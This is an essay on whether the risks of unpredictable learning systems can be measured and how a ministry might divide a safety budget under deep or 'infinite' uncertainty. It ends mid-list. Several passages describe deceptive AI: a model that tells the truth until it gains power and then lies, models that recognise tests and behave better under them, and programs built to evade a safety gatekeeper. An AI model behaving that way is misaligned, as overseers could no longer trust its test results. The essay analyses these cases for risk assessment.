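# Undefinable risk: whether unpredictable learning systems have risks that can be measured, and how to choose if they do not

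## What does it mean to say that a risk cannot be defined?

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm would follow. Insurers, engineers and governments use it to decide what a precaution is worth. It works well for house fires and car crashes, which happen often enough to leave good records, and less well for events that have happened rarely or never. Economists have argued since at least the 1920s that some events have no measurable probability at all. Some people now make the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI), saying that AI systems behave too unpredictably for anyone to define their risk.

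The question matters in practice when one fund has to cover several dangers. Suppose a ministry has €300 million a year to divide between flood defence, pandemic preparation and AI safety, meaning research and oversight to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Its hydrologists have a century of river levels, its epidemiologists have a handful of past pandemics, no two much alike, and its AI advisers have no past catastrophes to count. The difference is one of degree, because governments already deal with some risks they can't fully quantify. An article in Lawfare gives pandemics and climate change as examples, though it adds that the uncertainty about AI is currently greater.

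The AI advisers have to judge a learning system, which gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees because somebody wrote that rule, and anyone can read it. The makers of a learning system choose the data and the training method, but they have to test the result to find out what it does.

### Risk as a number and risk as a list

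The simplest measure of a risk is its expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. If a flood costing €2 billion has a 1-in-50 chance of happening in any year, and a year without a flood costs nothing, the expected loss is 0.02 × €2 billion, or €40 million a year. A barrier that cuts the chance to 1 in 200 lowers the expected loss to €10 million a year. By this measure, the ministry should pay up to the difference, €30 million a year, for the barrier. The same calculation gives the break-even probability, which is the probability, or reduction in probability, at which a precaution is worth exactly what it costs. A barrier costing €20 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the flood by one percentage point, because 1% of €2 billion is €20 million.

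Engineers often treat this product as the risk itself. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives "probability multiplied by consequences" as a common definition, with euros per year as a possible unit. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) argues that this definition is misleading. A 1-in-50,000 annual chance of losing €2 trillion has the same expected loss as the flood, €40 million a year, but few finance ministers would consider the two risks equivalent.

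They proposed that a risk is the full answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole set:

*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

A "risk curve" plots the probability, across all the scenarios, of suffering at least a given amount of damage. Taking the expected loss reduces this curve to one number and discards its shape. Kaplan and Garrick also allowed for doubt about the curve itself. In their final version, a risk is a family of curves, each marked with the analyst's confidence that the true frequencies are no higher than that curve shows.

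On this definition, a risk depends partly on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in for his letters, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick deny that there is an "absolute" risk behind such judgements, but they hold that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same assessment.

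Official definitions of risk also use probability. *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2025) cites two examples. In 1983 Britain's Royal Society defined risk as the probability that a particular adverse event occurs, and the European Union's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Anyone who accepts such a definition but believes that no probability is available has to conclude that there is no risk in the defined sense, even though the danger may be as great as ever.

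### Randomness and lack of knowledge

A probability can be missing for different reasons. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which the player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Which face lands up is random, and risk analysts call this aleatoric uncertainty. The three unseen faces are fixed, but the player does not know what is on them, which is epistemic uncertainty.

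Lohn gives three defensible answers to how likely the die is to land on a star. One of the six faces certainly has a star, so the evidence in favour amounts to 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. And since a third of the visible faces have stars, a player pressed for a single probability might say 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the unseen faces. Turning the die over would close it, while rolling it well would help only by slowly revealing those faces. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly of this unseen-face kind, and that a single probability is a poor way to express it because it hides how much of the answer rests on evidence.

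Kaplan and Garrick took nearly the opposite view. They used "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They defined the second using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Saying that an event has probability 0.632 means being exactly as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. A probability in this sense needs no record of past cases. Where data are lacking, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Much of the disagreement over undefinable risk depends on which of these two meanings people give to "probability". Those who mean a frequency will find none for an unprecedented event. It is always possible to state a degree of confidence instead, but whoever does so has to explain why anyone else should trust it.

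### Knight and Keynes on uncertainty

The standard source for the idea of unmeasurable uncertainty is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), by the American economist Frank Knight. He distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. For a perfect die, one can calculate it. For fires, an insurer has to count how many buildings of a given type burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and can only estimate, because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no class of similar cases to count.

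To explain profit, Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the rest "uncertainty". Champagne bottles burst in the cellar at a steady rate, so the producer treats the breakage as a fixed cost and passes it on to the customer. Insurance also turns fire losses into a fixed cost, by pooling many buildings. Pooling cannot remove the uncertainty of a one-off business judgement, and in Knight's theory this uncertainty makes profit possible.

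Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is about what can be measured and insured, and he thought people could still choose when they could not measure. People who cite him for the view that some dangers are beyond calculation tend to leave out his qualifications. He wrote that there are "all gradations" between a uniform class of cases and a unique one, and that the extremes probably never occur. He insisted that people faced with a unique decision do judge the probability, and also judge how far to trust that estimate. He thought a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as though the chances were equal, even if the true ratio were three to one. For a single case, he saw "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty.

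John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of almost the same name, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and the weather is only moderately so. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention are all uncertain. For these there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever", he wrote. "We simply do not know." Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, dates this passage to 1921, the year of Knight's book, but it appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 1937. Keynes had, however, already argued in 1921 that not all probabilities can be measured.

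In the next sentence of the article, Keynes observed that the need to act forces practical people "to overlook this awkward fact" and to behave as if they had properly calculated the advantages and disadvantages, each weighted by its probability. They do this, he thought, by treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, by assuming that current prices already reflect what lies ahead, and by copying everyone else. He had a low opinion of these habits and described them as liable to collapse without warning.

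Later writers have refined the vocabulary, and Sunstein's version is convenient. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under bounded uncertainty, they know that a probability or a loss lies within some range, but know nothing about where in the range it falls. Such a range can be almost as good as an exact figure (1.99% to 2%) or almost useless (1% to 99%). Under ignorance, people cannot even name some of the outcomes. Knight allowed for something like this when he mentioned events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Deep uncertainty is the general term for decisions in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the outcomes or the right model. These conditions need not be permanent, and Sunstein notes that time and research can turn ignorance into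 uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk.

### Three meanings of "undefinable"

A person who calls a risk undefinable may mean that its probability is unknown, that nobody can list its outcomes, or that the loss has no upper limit. People easily confuse these claims, and answering one does little to answer the others.

When the probability is unknown, the ministry can describe a severe influenza pandemic in detail but cannot say whether the yearly chance is 1% or 3%. It can state an imprecise probability, which is a degree of belief given as a set or range of probabilities instead of one number, and then check whether the decision changes anywhere inside the range. If a vaccine stockpile already pays for itself at a yearly chance of 0.5%, the officials don't need to settle whether the chance is 1% or 3%. The ministry can also use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as maximin, which picks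 the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

A range of probabilities doesn't help an analyst who cannot list the possible outcomes, or event space, to which the probabilities would apply. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can complete this list for the most advanced AI. They contrast this with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, and lacks only the rate. With AI, they write, "even the relevant events cannot be fully enumerated", which puts the problem beyond Knightian uncertainty. They propose that teams write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters then estimate a probability and a loss for each. Insurers have done something similar for terrorism, when a United States government programme asked them to estimate their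 losses from an invented car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

Kaplan and Garrick had met the same complaint from critics of nuclear safety studies, who said they worried about the accidents nobody had thought of. They responded by adding a line labelled "other" to the list and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing of the kind had happened in all the years of operation so far. This gives the unlisted scenarios a probability but not a level of damage, the third entry in the triplet, which is hard to estimate for an event nobody can describe. A technology with few years of operation also provides little evidence for estimating the frequency.

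The claim that a loss has no upper limit is different again, and weaker than it sounds. In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, the damage from each event follows an exponential distribution. This model has no largest possible loss, but huge losses are so improbable that the average is finite. Calling the loss infinite is a more serious problem, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so better evidence about the probability no longer changes the expected loss. Resolving this requires examining how people value losses.

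Human extinction caused by AI, the case people most often have in mind, shows why the meanings need separating. The outcome is easy to name, but people dispute its probability, and some add that the loss would be infinite. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. The many smaller or stranger harms that learning systems might cause are harder to name. Each would do limited damage, but nobody has a full list.

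### The argument and the reply

The argument that such risks cannot be weighed against others runs as follows.

1. Learning systems behave unpredictably.
2. Defining a risk requires probabilities for its outcomes.
3. So nobody can define the risk of a learning system.
4. So nobody can compare that risk with other risks, such as those of floods and pandemics.

Zanotti and colleagues defend something close to the first three steps for general-purpose AI systems, which users can turn to tasks their designers never had in mind. They say it is easy to foresee that someone will trick such a system into writing malicious software, but unclear how to give that event a probability before the system is in wide use. They claim this for many AI systems but not all, and they do not take the fourth step. Instead, they propose that assessments describe uncertainty alongside risk. Carpenter and colleagues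 do not take the fourth step either, since they want underwriters to put numbers on AI scenarios. "Define" in step 3 can have any of the three meanings above, and step 4 would need a separate defence for each.

The reply is that anyone who divides a budget has already compared the risks, so the fourth step is wrong even if the first three are granted for the sake of argument. Suppose the ministry allocates €200 million to floods, €90 million to pandemics and €10 million to AI safety. It could have moved another million from flood walls to AI safety and did not, so it has treated that million as better spent on the walls, whatever its officials say about definitions. Giving AI safety nothing would also have been a ranking, and so would an equal split. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point at the start of their paper, where they wrote that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between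 risks. To decide whether a safer design is worth its extra cost, they asked what else the money could do, and suggested that spending it on car safety or drinking water might reduce risk more.

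## Does unpredictable behaviour make a learning system's risk undefinable?

A ministry that divides its budget among floods, pandemics and AI is comparing their risks, but the comparison may have no basis. If nobody can say anything about how likely a learning system is to cause harm, the €10 million for AI safety is arbitrary, and €1 million or €100 million would have been just as defensible. Whether this is so depends on whether unpredictable behaviour makes risk undefinable. The case that it does is stronger than the four-line argument suggests.

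### Sources of unpredictability

Training adjusts a system until it performs well on a set of examples, and leaves open what it does elsewhere. Suppose the examples are three inputs, 1, 2 and 3, and the correct outputs are also 1, 2 and 3. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* fits them, but so does

*f*(*x*) = *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

for any value of *c*, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At *x* = 10 the simple rule gives 10 and the other gives 10 + 504*c*, which can be any number at all. Training methods favour some rules over others, but the examples alone don't settle the matter. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers assume that it has learned to solve mazes. It may instead have learned to favour red, in which case it might start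 painting the ground once it has access to red paint.

Abilities can also appear with little warning as developers train larger models, partly because improvements on each step of a task compound. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability to a tester who measures only completed tasks.

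Recent research makes forecasting look more feasible than it did in the early 2020s, when reports of such jumps made it seem close to hopeless. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites 2025 work in which accuracy under controlled conditions often follows a simple power law in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Developers can then extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. The paper also cites studies in which further training after the main run brings out latent abilities, so that models with similar compute differ widely. A developer who keeps the training method fixed can therefore forecast scores on many existing tests, but not on tests that nobody has thought of writing. An outsider who knows only the compute can forecast much less.

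The conditions of use change too. Zanotti and colleagues divide risk into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (the people and property it could reach) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). For an earthquake, engineers can map the danger zone, count the people living there and inspect the buildings. All three are hard to estimate for general-purpose AI, because users keep finding new uses for the same system and each use affects different people. Zanotti and colleagues think estimating them may be feasible for a rule-based system in a controlled environment.

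Some systems also keep learning from their users or rewrite their own code after the test, so they are no longer the systems that the tester examined. Others may behave differently because somebody is testing them. Carpenter and colleagues point out that even open-ended testing cannot fully reveal the risks of a model that conceals what it can do.

All this is a serious objection to measuring the risk. A failure rate from a test indicates how often a system will fail in future only if future use resembles the test, and with learning systems it might not, for several independent reasons.

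### Rules that fit the same test results

Arvan (2025), a philosopher at the University of Tampa, goes further in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, and claims that reliable safety testing is impossible. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything the model did before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but the second rule can be rewritten with any later date, so there are endless rules like it. Arvan concludes that researchers can never know which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves.

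The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle about emeralds in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far fits both the rule "emeralds are green" and the rule "emeralds examined before 2050 are green and the rest are blue". The puzzle affects every inference from past cases to future ones, including the inference that a bridge will carry tomorrow's traffic. If it made the risk of a language model undefinable, it would also make the risk of a flood undefinable, so AI would pose no special difficulty for the ministry.

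Even infinitely many harmful rules can have a small total probability. If their probabilities are 1/200, 1/400, 1/800 and so on without end, the total is 1/100. Anyone who assigns these probabilities still has to justify them, and counting the rules won't help.

Arvan's argument is stronger for learning systems than for emeralds, because there may be a mechanism that would make a learning system's behaviour switch, while nobody knows of anything that would turn emeralds blue in 2050. Arvan says that language models can tell when they are being tested and give the answers they expect testers to want. Such a model could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. This is a good reason to raise the probability of the harmful rules and to trust test results less, but not to give up on probability. Arvan uses probability himself when he writes that if a model were misaligned, meaning that it had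 goals its makers did not intend, people would "probably" find out only after it had hidden this for long enough to cause harm.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The argument in Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, doesn't depend on test data. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person and reasons by contradiction:

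1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is.
5. So no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

The move from step 2 to step 3 works only if the person can predict every decision. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal, but that does not make the beginner as good at chess. So the proof does not rule out predicting many of a superintelligence's decisions. This is consistent with Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability as an inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently". The proof also assumes that the person works unaided. Someone who ran an identical copy of the system with the same inputs on a faster computer would know its decisions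 in advance without being any smarter.

A larger difficulty is that the proof is about decisions, but risk depends on their results. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would choose. As Yampolskiy says, they could predict that it would try to win. Anyone betting on the match needed only the probability of a win. Chess players estimate such probabilities from past results. Under the widely used Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91% of the available points.

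Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-random statistical analysis, though he writes that it limits how well such analysis can do. He also cites physicists who found that some processes are predictable on a large scale even though the only way to learn their details is to run them. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but that people can still make it safer, and judging one system safer than another requires comparing their risks.

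Chess is a favourable example, however, because Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, the rules limited what could happen on the board, and only its skill was in doubt. A learning system's goal is often in doubt as well. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a claim about such a system's goals is either a summary of its behaviour or a guess about what the system learned in training. In both cases, people must be able to predict the behaviour before they can rely on the claim. Knowing that a system is highly capable gives people a reason to expect it to achieve its goal, but doesn't help them judge whether the goal is harmful.

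They also give their own argument that no simple procedure can determine with certainty whether an intelligent system would do harm. If one existed, the system could apply it to itself and learn the outcome of its own deliberation before deliberating. They think this is impossible because the outcome depends on actually weighing the reasons.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that the argument fails if the procedure gives only a probability. People often predict with high confidence, for example, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They reply that a probabilistic forecast would need a provable error margin, and that no reliable method exists for systems likely to have general intelligence. They add that, by the good regulator theorem, anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, so the forecasting tool might be as dangerous as the system itself. Their demand for a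 proven margin is reasonable for someone deciding whether to release such a system, but the ministry has to act without one, as it does for pandemics. The theorem is less relevant, because estimating how often something fails is easier than controlling it, just as a life insurer can estimate death rates without a model of any customer's heart.

At the end of the essay they decline to give a probability of catastrophe, but they say their argument gives reason to think a catastrophe is more likely. That is a judgement about probability, though a much weaker one than a number.

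### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Other arguments come from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses Turing's result to prove a similar one about harm.

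Suppose a procedure *Harm*(*R*, *D*) could always determine whether program *R*, run on data *D*, harms humans. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* stops, so applying *Harm* to it would determine whether *T* stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so *Harm* cannot exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

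The proof rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it can still be possible to know what a particular program will do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes this point with the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is entirely predictable. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but there is still a proof of Pythagoras' theorem.

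Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so checking it would mean checking every program. CSER answers that engineers could design a system that does not run arbitrary programs, but concedes that such a system might still be too complex to predict in practice. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also accept Rice's theorem but argue that engineers can build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. Developers train today's large language models rather than assembling them this way.

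Alfonseca and colleagues write that, because of their theorem, people who judge whether a machine is harmful will at best have to accept an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero. Nobody knows how to get close to that best case for a large learning system. But a theorem that allows an arbitrarily small error rate cannot show that the risk has no measure.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. Even if a system is certified safe today, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Using a more capable AI to check the system raises the same question about that AI. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, although the calculation might be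 too long to carry out. For the ministry, this means an assessment applies to one version of a system and lapses when the system changes.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) shows how a problem can be undecidable in general and still have measurable frequencies. It considers a gatekeeper who decides which programs may run. If a program is going to do something forbidden, the gatekeeper will see it by watching for long enough. But no amount of watching can clear every safe program, because the next step could always be the forbidden one. One example program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, is true.

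Pérez-Acle then tested 2.2 million random programs, each between 4 and 24 instructions long. Of those whose status could be resolved, about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that checked only the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Checking 32 steps reduced this to 0.2%, and checking 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length. But when a program was written to defeat a particular gatekeeper, every gatekeeper that took a shortcut misjudged the program written against it. Only a gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole time allowed was always right.

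Pérez-Acle says that the theorems give no probability of harm and that a different mix of programs would produce different rates. The theorems are therefore not evidence that harm has no frequency. But the low miss rates come from random programs, and they would not carry over to programs designed or trained to get past the test.

### Unpredictable events with stable frequencies

Insurers cover events that they cannot predict individually. Suppose a life insurer has 100,000 customers, each with a 0.2% chance of dying in the coming year. It does not know which of them will die, but it expects 200 deaths. If the deaths are independent, their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(100,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 14, so the number of deaths will be between 172 and 228 in roughly 19 years out of 20.

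This stability depends on several conditions. The insurer needs many customers, and this year's have to resemble those in its records. Each customer's death must be mostly independent of the others. People also have to agree on what counts as a death and record each one. This is easy for deaths but harder for other harms. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine needed over a century to develop the standard vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let regulators count and compare the harms of drugs.

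Independence matters more than one might expect. If *n* customers each have a probability *p* of dying, and the correlation between any two deaths is *ρ*, the variance of the number of deaths (the square of the standard deviation) is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With *ρ* = 0, the standard deviation is the 14 calculated above. If a shared danger such as an epidemic raises *ρ* to just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 447, more than twice the expected number of deaths. Signing up more customers barely reduces the relative risk, because at that *ρ* the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the number of customers.

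Learning systems meet some of these conditions. A chatbot that answers millions of medical questions provides plenty of cases. If its developer doesn't change the model and people keep using it in the same way, the share of answers that give a wrong drug dose should be fairly stable, even though nobody can predict which answers will be wrong. If the developer replaces the model or a new group of people starts using it, past records become less reliable for predicting that share. Tests can also mislead, because a model may behave better when tested than in ordinary use. Insurers face a similar problem with applicants who hide an illness, but models have no established equivalent of a medical examination.

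Independence is the condition that learning systems break most seriously. Ten thousand copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so their mistakes don't partly cancel out the way the mistakes of doctors with different training and habits do. An input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too, and an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them at once. A system can therefore have a low, steady failure rate for years and then fail in thousands of places on the same day.

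Counting is no help at all with a catastrophe that has never happened, where the ministry has only degrees of confidence to work with.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

People at least know to look for a wrong drug dose. Carpenter and colleagues object that for the most advanced AI, nobody can list the event space, the full set of possible outcomes. They say that in the standard mathematics, probabilities apply to events that do not overlap and that somebody can describe. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They also warn against assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record, which the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

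One reply is that a list can be complete without being detailed. Every possible outcome must fall under exactly one heading, but the headings can be as broad as the analyst likes. Carpenter and colleagues themselves suggest four broad classes of AI catastrophe, namely disruption of critical infrastructure such as transport, attacks on energy systems, biological agents and military escalation. Adding "no catastrophe" and "any other catastrophe", which is equivalent to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line, makes the list complete. The analyst also needs a rule for events that fit two headings, such as a power cut during a military crisis, and could use the heading that accounts for most of the loss. Six probabilities that add up to one then satisfy the mathematical requirements.

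Analysts can do without the catch-all if they sort outcomes by size instead of cause. Whatever AI systems do in a given year, they will cause fewer than 10 deaths, or 10 to 999, or 1,000 to 999,999, or a million or more. Life insurers do something similar when they count deaths from all causes together. Their figures for 1980 would have included any customers who died of AIDS, a disease that doctors first described in 1981. But insurers could not have predicted from those figures how many people the disease would kill over the next fifteen years.

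Assigning probabilities without a detailed list is therefore possible, but finding good values for them is much harder. Suppose the ministry's advisers put the expected loss from the AI catastrophes they can name at €40 million a year. For "any other catastrophe", they can say only that the yearly probability is between 0.1% and 1% and the loss between €1 billion and €1 trillion. Including that heading makes the list complete, but it adds between €1 million and €10 billion a year, a range so wide that the total is almost useless.

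Experience can narrow part of this range. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Turing's, published a way to estimate how often something new will turn up. Suppose officials have sorted 1,000 AI incidents by type, and 50 of those incidents are each the only one of their type. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then roughly 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The method assumes that future incidents arise in the same way as past ones, which may not be true once developers release a more capable model. It also does not estimate how bad a new type of incident would be.

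A catch-all doesn't help the ministry choose precautions either. If the ministry is worried about an attack on the power grid, it can pay for backup generators and estimate how much they would help. But the only protection it can buy against "any other catastrophe" is general, such as spare hospital capacity or a way to shut AI systems down quickly, and it has little idea how much of the unlisted risk this would remove. It can therefore work out how much a precaution must reduce the risk to justify its cost, but can't tell whether the precaution does so.

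Carpenter and colleagues propose a method in which underwriters price written scenarios, but it has the same gap. Its estimates cover only the catastrophes that have happened or that someone has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues add that analysts who have imagined many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is still missing.

### What unpredictability removes and what it leaves

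If a learning system is unpredictable, no one can forecast exactly what it will do next or guarantee its behaviour for every input and every later version. A catastrophe without precedent also has no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. But calculating an expected loss doesn't require an exact forecast, a guarantee or a past frequency, because a degree of confidence can serve as the probability.

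The ministry can estimate the probability and size of some losses better than others. If the government already uses an AI system to process benefit claims, its advisers can estimate the error rate fairly precisely by checking a sample of decisions, as long as the system and the claimants stay much the same. For an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, they can describe the event and estimate the damage from past blackouts, but they can give only a wide range for the probability. For catastrophes that nobody has imagined, they can give a rough probability at best and say almost nothing about the size of the loss. Of the three, only this last risk is close to undefinable, and that is more because the advisers don't know what to look for than because the system is unpredictable.

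## What happens to priorities when a possible loss is called infinite?

The ministry's advisers can say almost nothing about the size of the loss from catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Some people would call it infinite. They argue that if AI might end human history, the loss is beyond any finite figure, and the ministry cannot weigh it against floods in a budget. Taken literally, this argument leaves the ministry with no grounds for putting any risk first, including AI, even though it seems to favor AI.

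### The "infinite impact" report of 2015

In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on threats to humanity, published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. Its main authors, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, described the potential impact of these risks, which include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and AI, as "infinite", meaning that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They said the word was not a mathematical definition and that "nothing in reality can be infinite". They chose it because the usual economic tools stop making sense at that point. Money helps people set priorities, and without people there would be no economy or priorities.

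Pamlin and Armstrong traced the idea to LA-602, a report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They wrote that the physicist Edward Teller calculated that it could, Robert Oppenheimer halted the bomb project to check, and LA-602 concluded that Teller was wrong. This story doesn't fit the dates, because LA-602 is from 1946, a year after the United States tested and used the bomb. Teller was also one of its three authors. LA-602 compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would radiate away, and found that the radiated energy was always larger. It still called further work "highly desirable".

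In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth were more than about three in a million. Whether or not Buck had the figure right, nobody who thought the loss infinite could set such a limit, because a chance of one in a billion would be just as bad.

Pamlin and Armstrong also treated some chances of an infinite impact as worse than others. They gave rough probabilities for nine of the twelve risks, mostly for the next 100 years, and described these as placeholders. Their estimates were 0.005% for nuclear war, 0.01% for synthetic biology and 0.00003% for a super-volcano. They could only give a range of 0–10% for AI, which they considered the least understood risk. They had no figure for ecological catastrophe, global system collapse or bad global governance.

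### The arithmetic of infinity

If the loss were literally infinite, these probabilities would make no difference, because

*p* × ∞ = ∞ for every *p* greater than 0.

In the Global Challenges figures, nuclear war is about 170 times as likely as a super-volcano to have an infinite impact, but the two expected losses are equal because both are infinite. Suppose a safety programme cuts the chance of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. The expected loss is infinite before and after, so the benefit is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Only a programme that cut the chance to exactly zero would clearly help. Since 0 × ∞ is conventionally 0, the 0–10% range for AI gives an expected loss of zero at 0% and an infinite one at every other value.

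Ordinary losses also stop affecting the calculation. Adding a flood risk of €40 million a year to an infinite expected loss leaves it infinite, so the calculation shows no benefit from the flood barrier, even though the ministry's hydrologists know quite well what it would save. The ministry could give all its money to AI safety, give it all to flood defence or spend it on something that reduces neither risk. Each choice leaves some chance of extinction, so all three have an infinite expected loss. They also tie under maximin, because they share the same worst outcome.

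An infinite loss also doesn't count clearly against building advanced AI. Global Challenges suggests that an extremely intelligent AI could combat most of the other risks on its list. Building the AI might cause extinction, but an asteroid or a pandemic might also cause extinction if we don't have the AI to prevent it, so both choices have an infinite expected loss.

Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager, the argument of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal that a rational person should try to believe in God. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and everything else at stake is finite. Let *p* be the probability that God exists and *f* the finite value of believing if God does not. The expected value of believing is then

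*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞,

while the expected value of not believing is finite. Pascal's conclusion seems to follow for any *p* above zero, however small.

Hájek (2003) argued in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that Pascal's conclusion, that we should try to believe in God, doesn't follow even if every premise is true. Someone could toss a coin and try to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as trying to believe outright. So does a plan to believe only after winning the lottery, or even going out for a beer, because there is some chance that the drinker will end up believing anyway. Pascal's argument works for any positive probability of an infinite reward, however small. Every possible action carries some such probability, so every action comes out equally good.

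The same problem affects conservation, where some writers have proposed giving parts of nature infinite value to protect them from economic arguments. Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010), in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, argue that this would cripple conservation. A large mangrove forest would be worth no more than a small one. Doing nothing for an endangered species would be as good as protecting it, because the species might survive unaided. They also doubt that anyone really holds such values, since a person who did would be as happy with a small chance of saving the species as with a large one.

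### An infinite expectation from finite losses

An expected loss can also be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known example, which he called a dismal theorem, in his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

1. Extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. In one standard model, an extra unit is worth 1/*C*², where *C* is consumption as a fraction of today's level. It is worth 4 times as much if consumption has halved and 16 times as much if it has fallen to a quarter. As *C* approaches zero, this value grows without limit.
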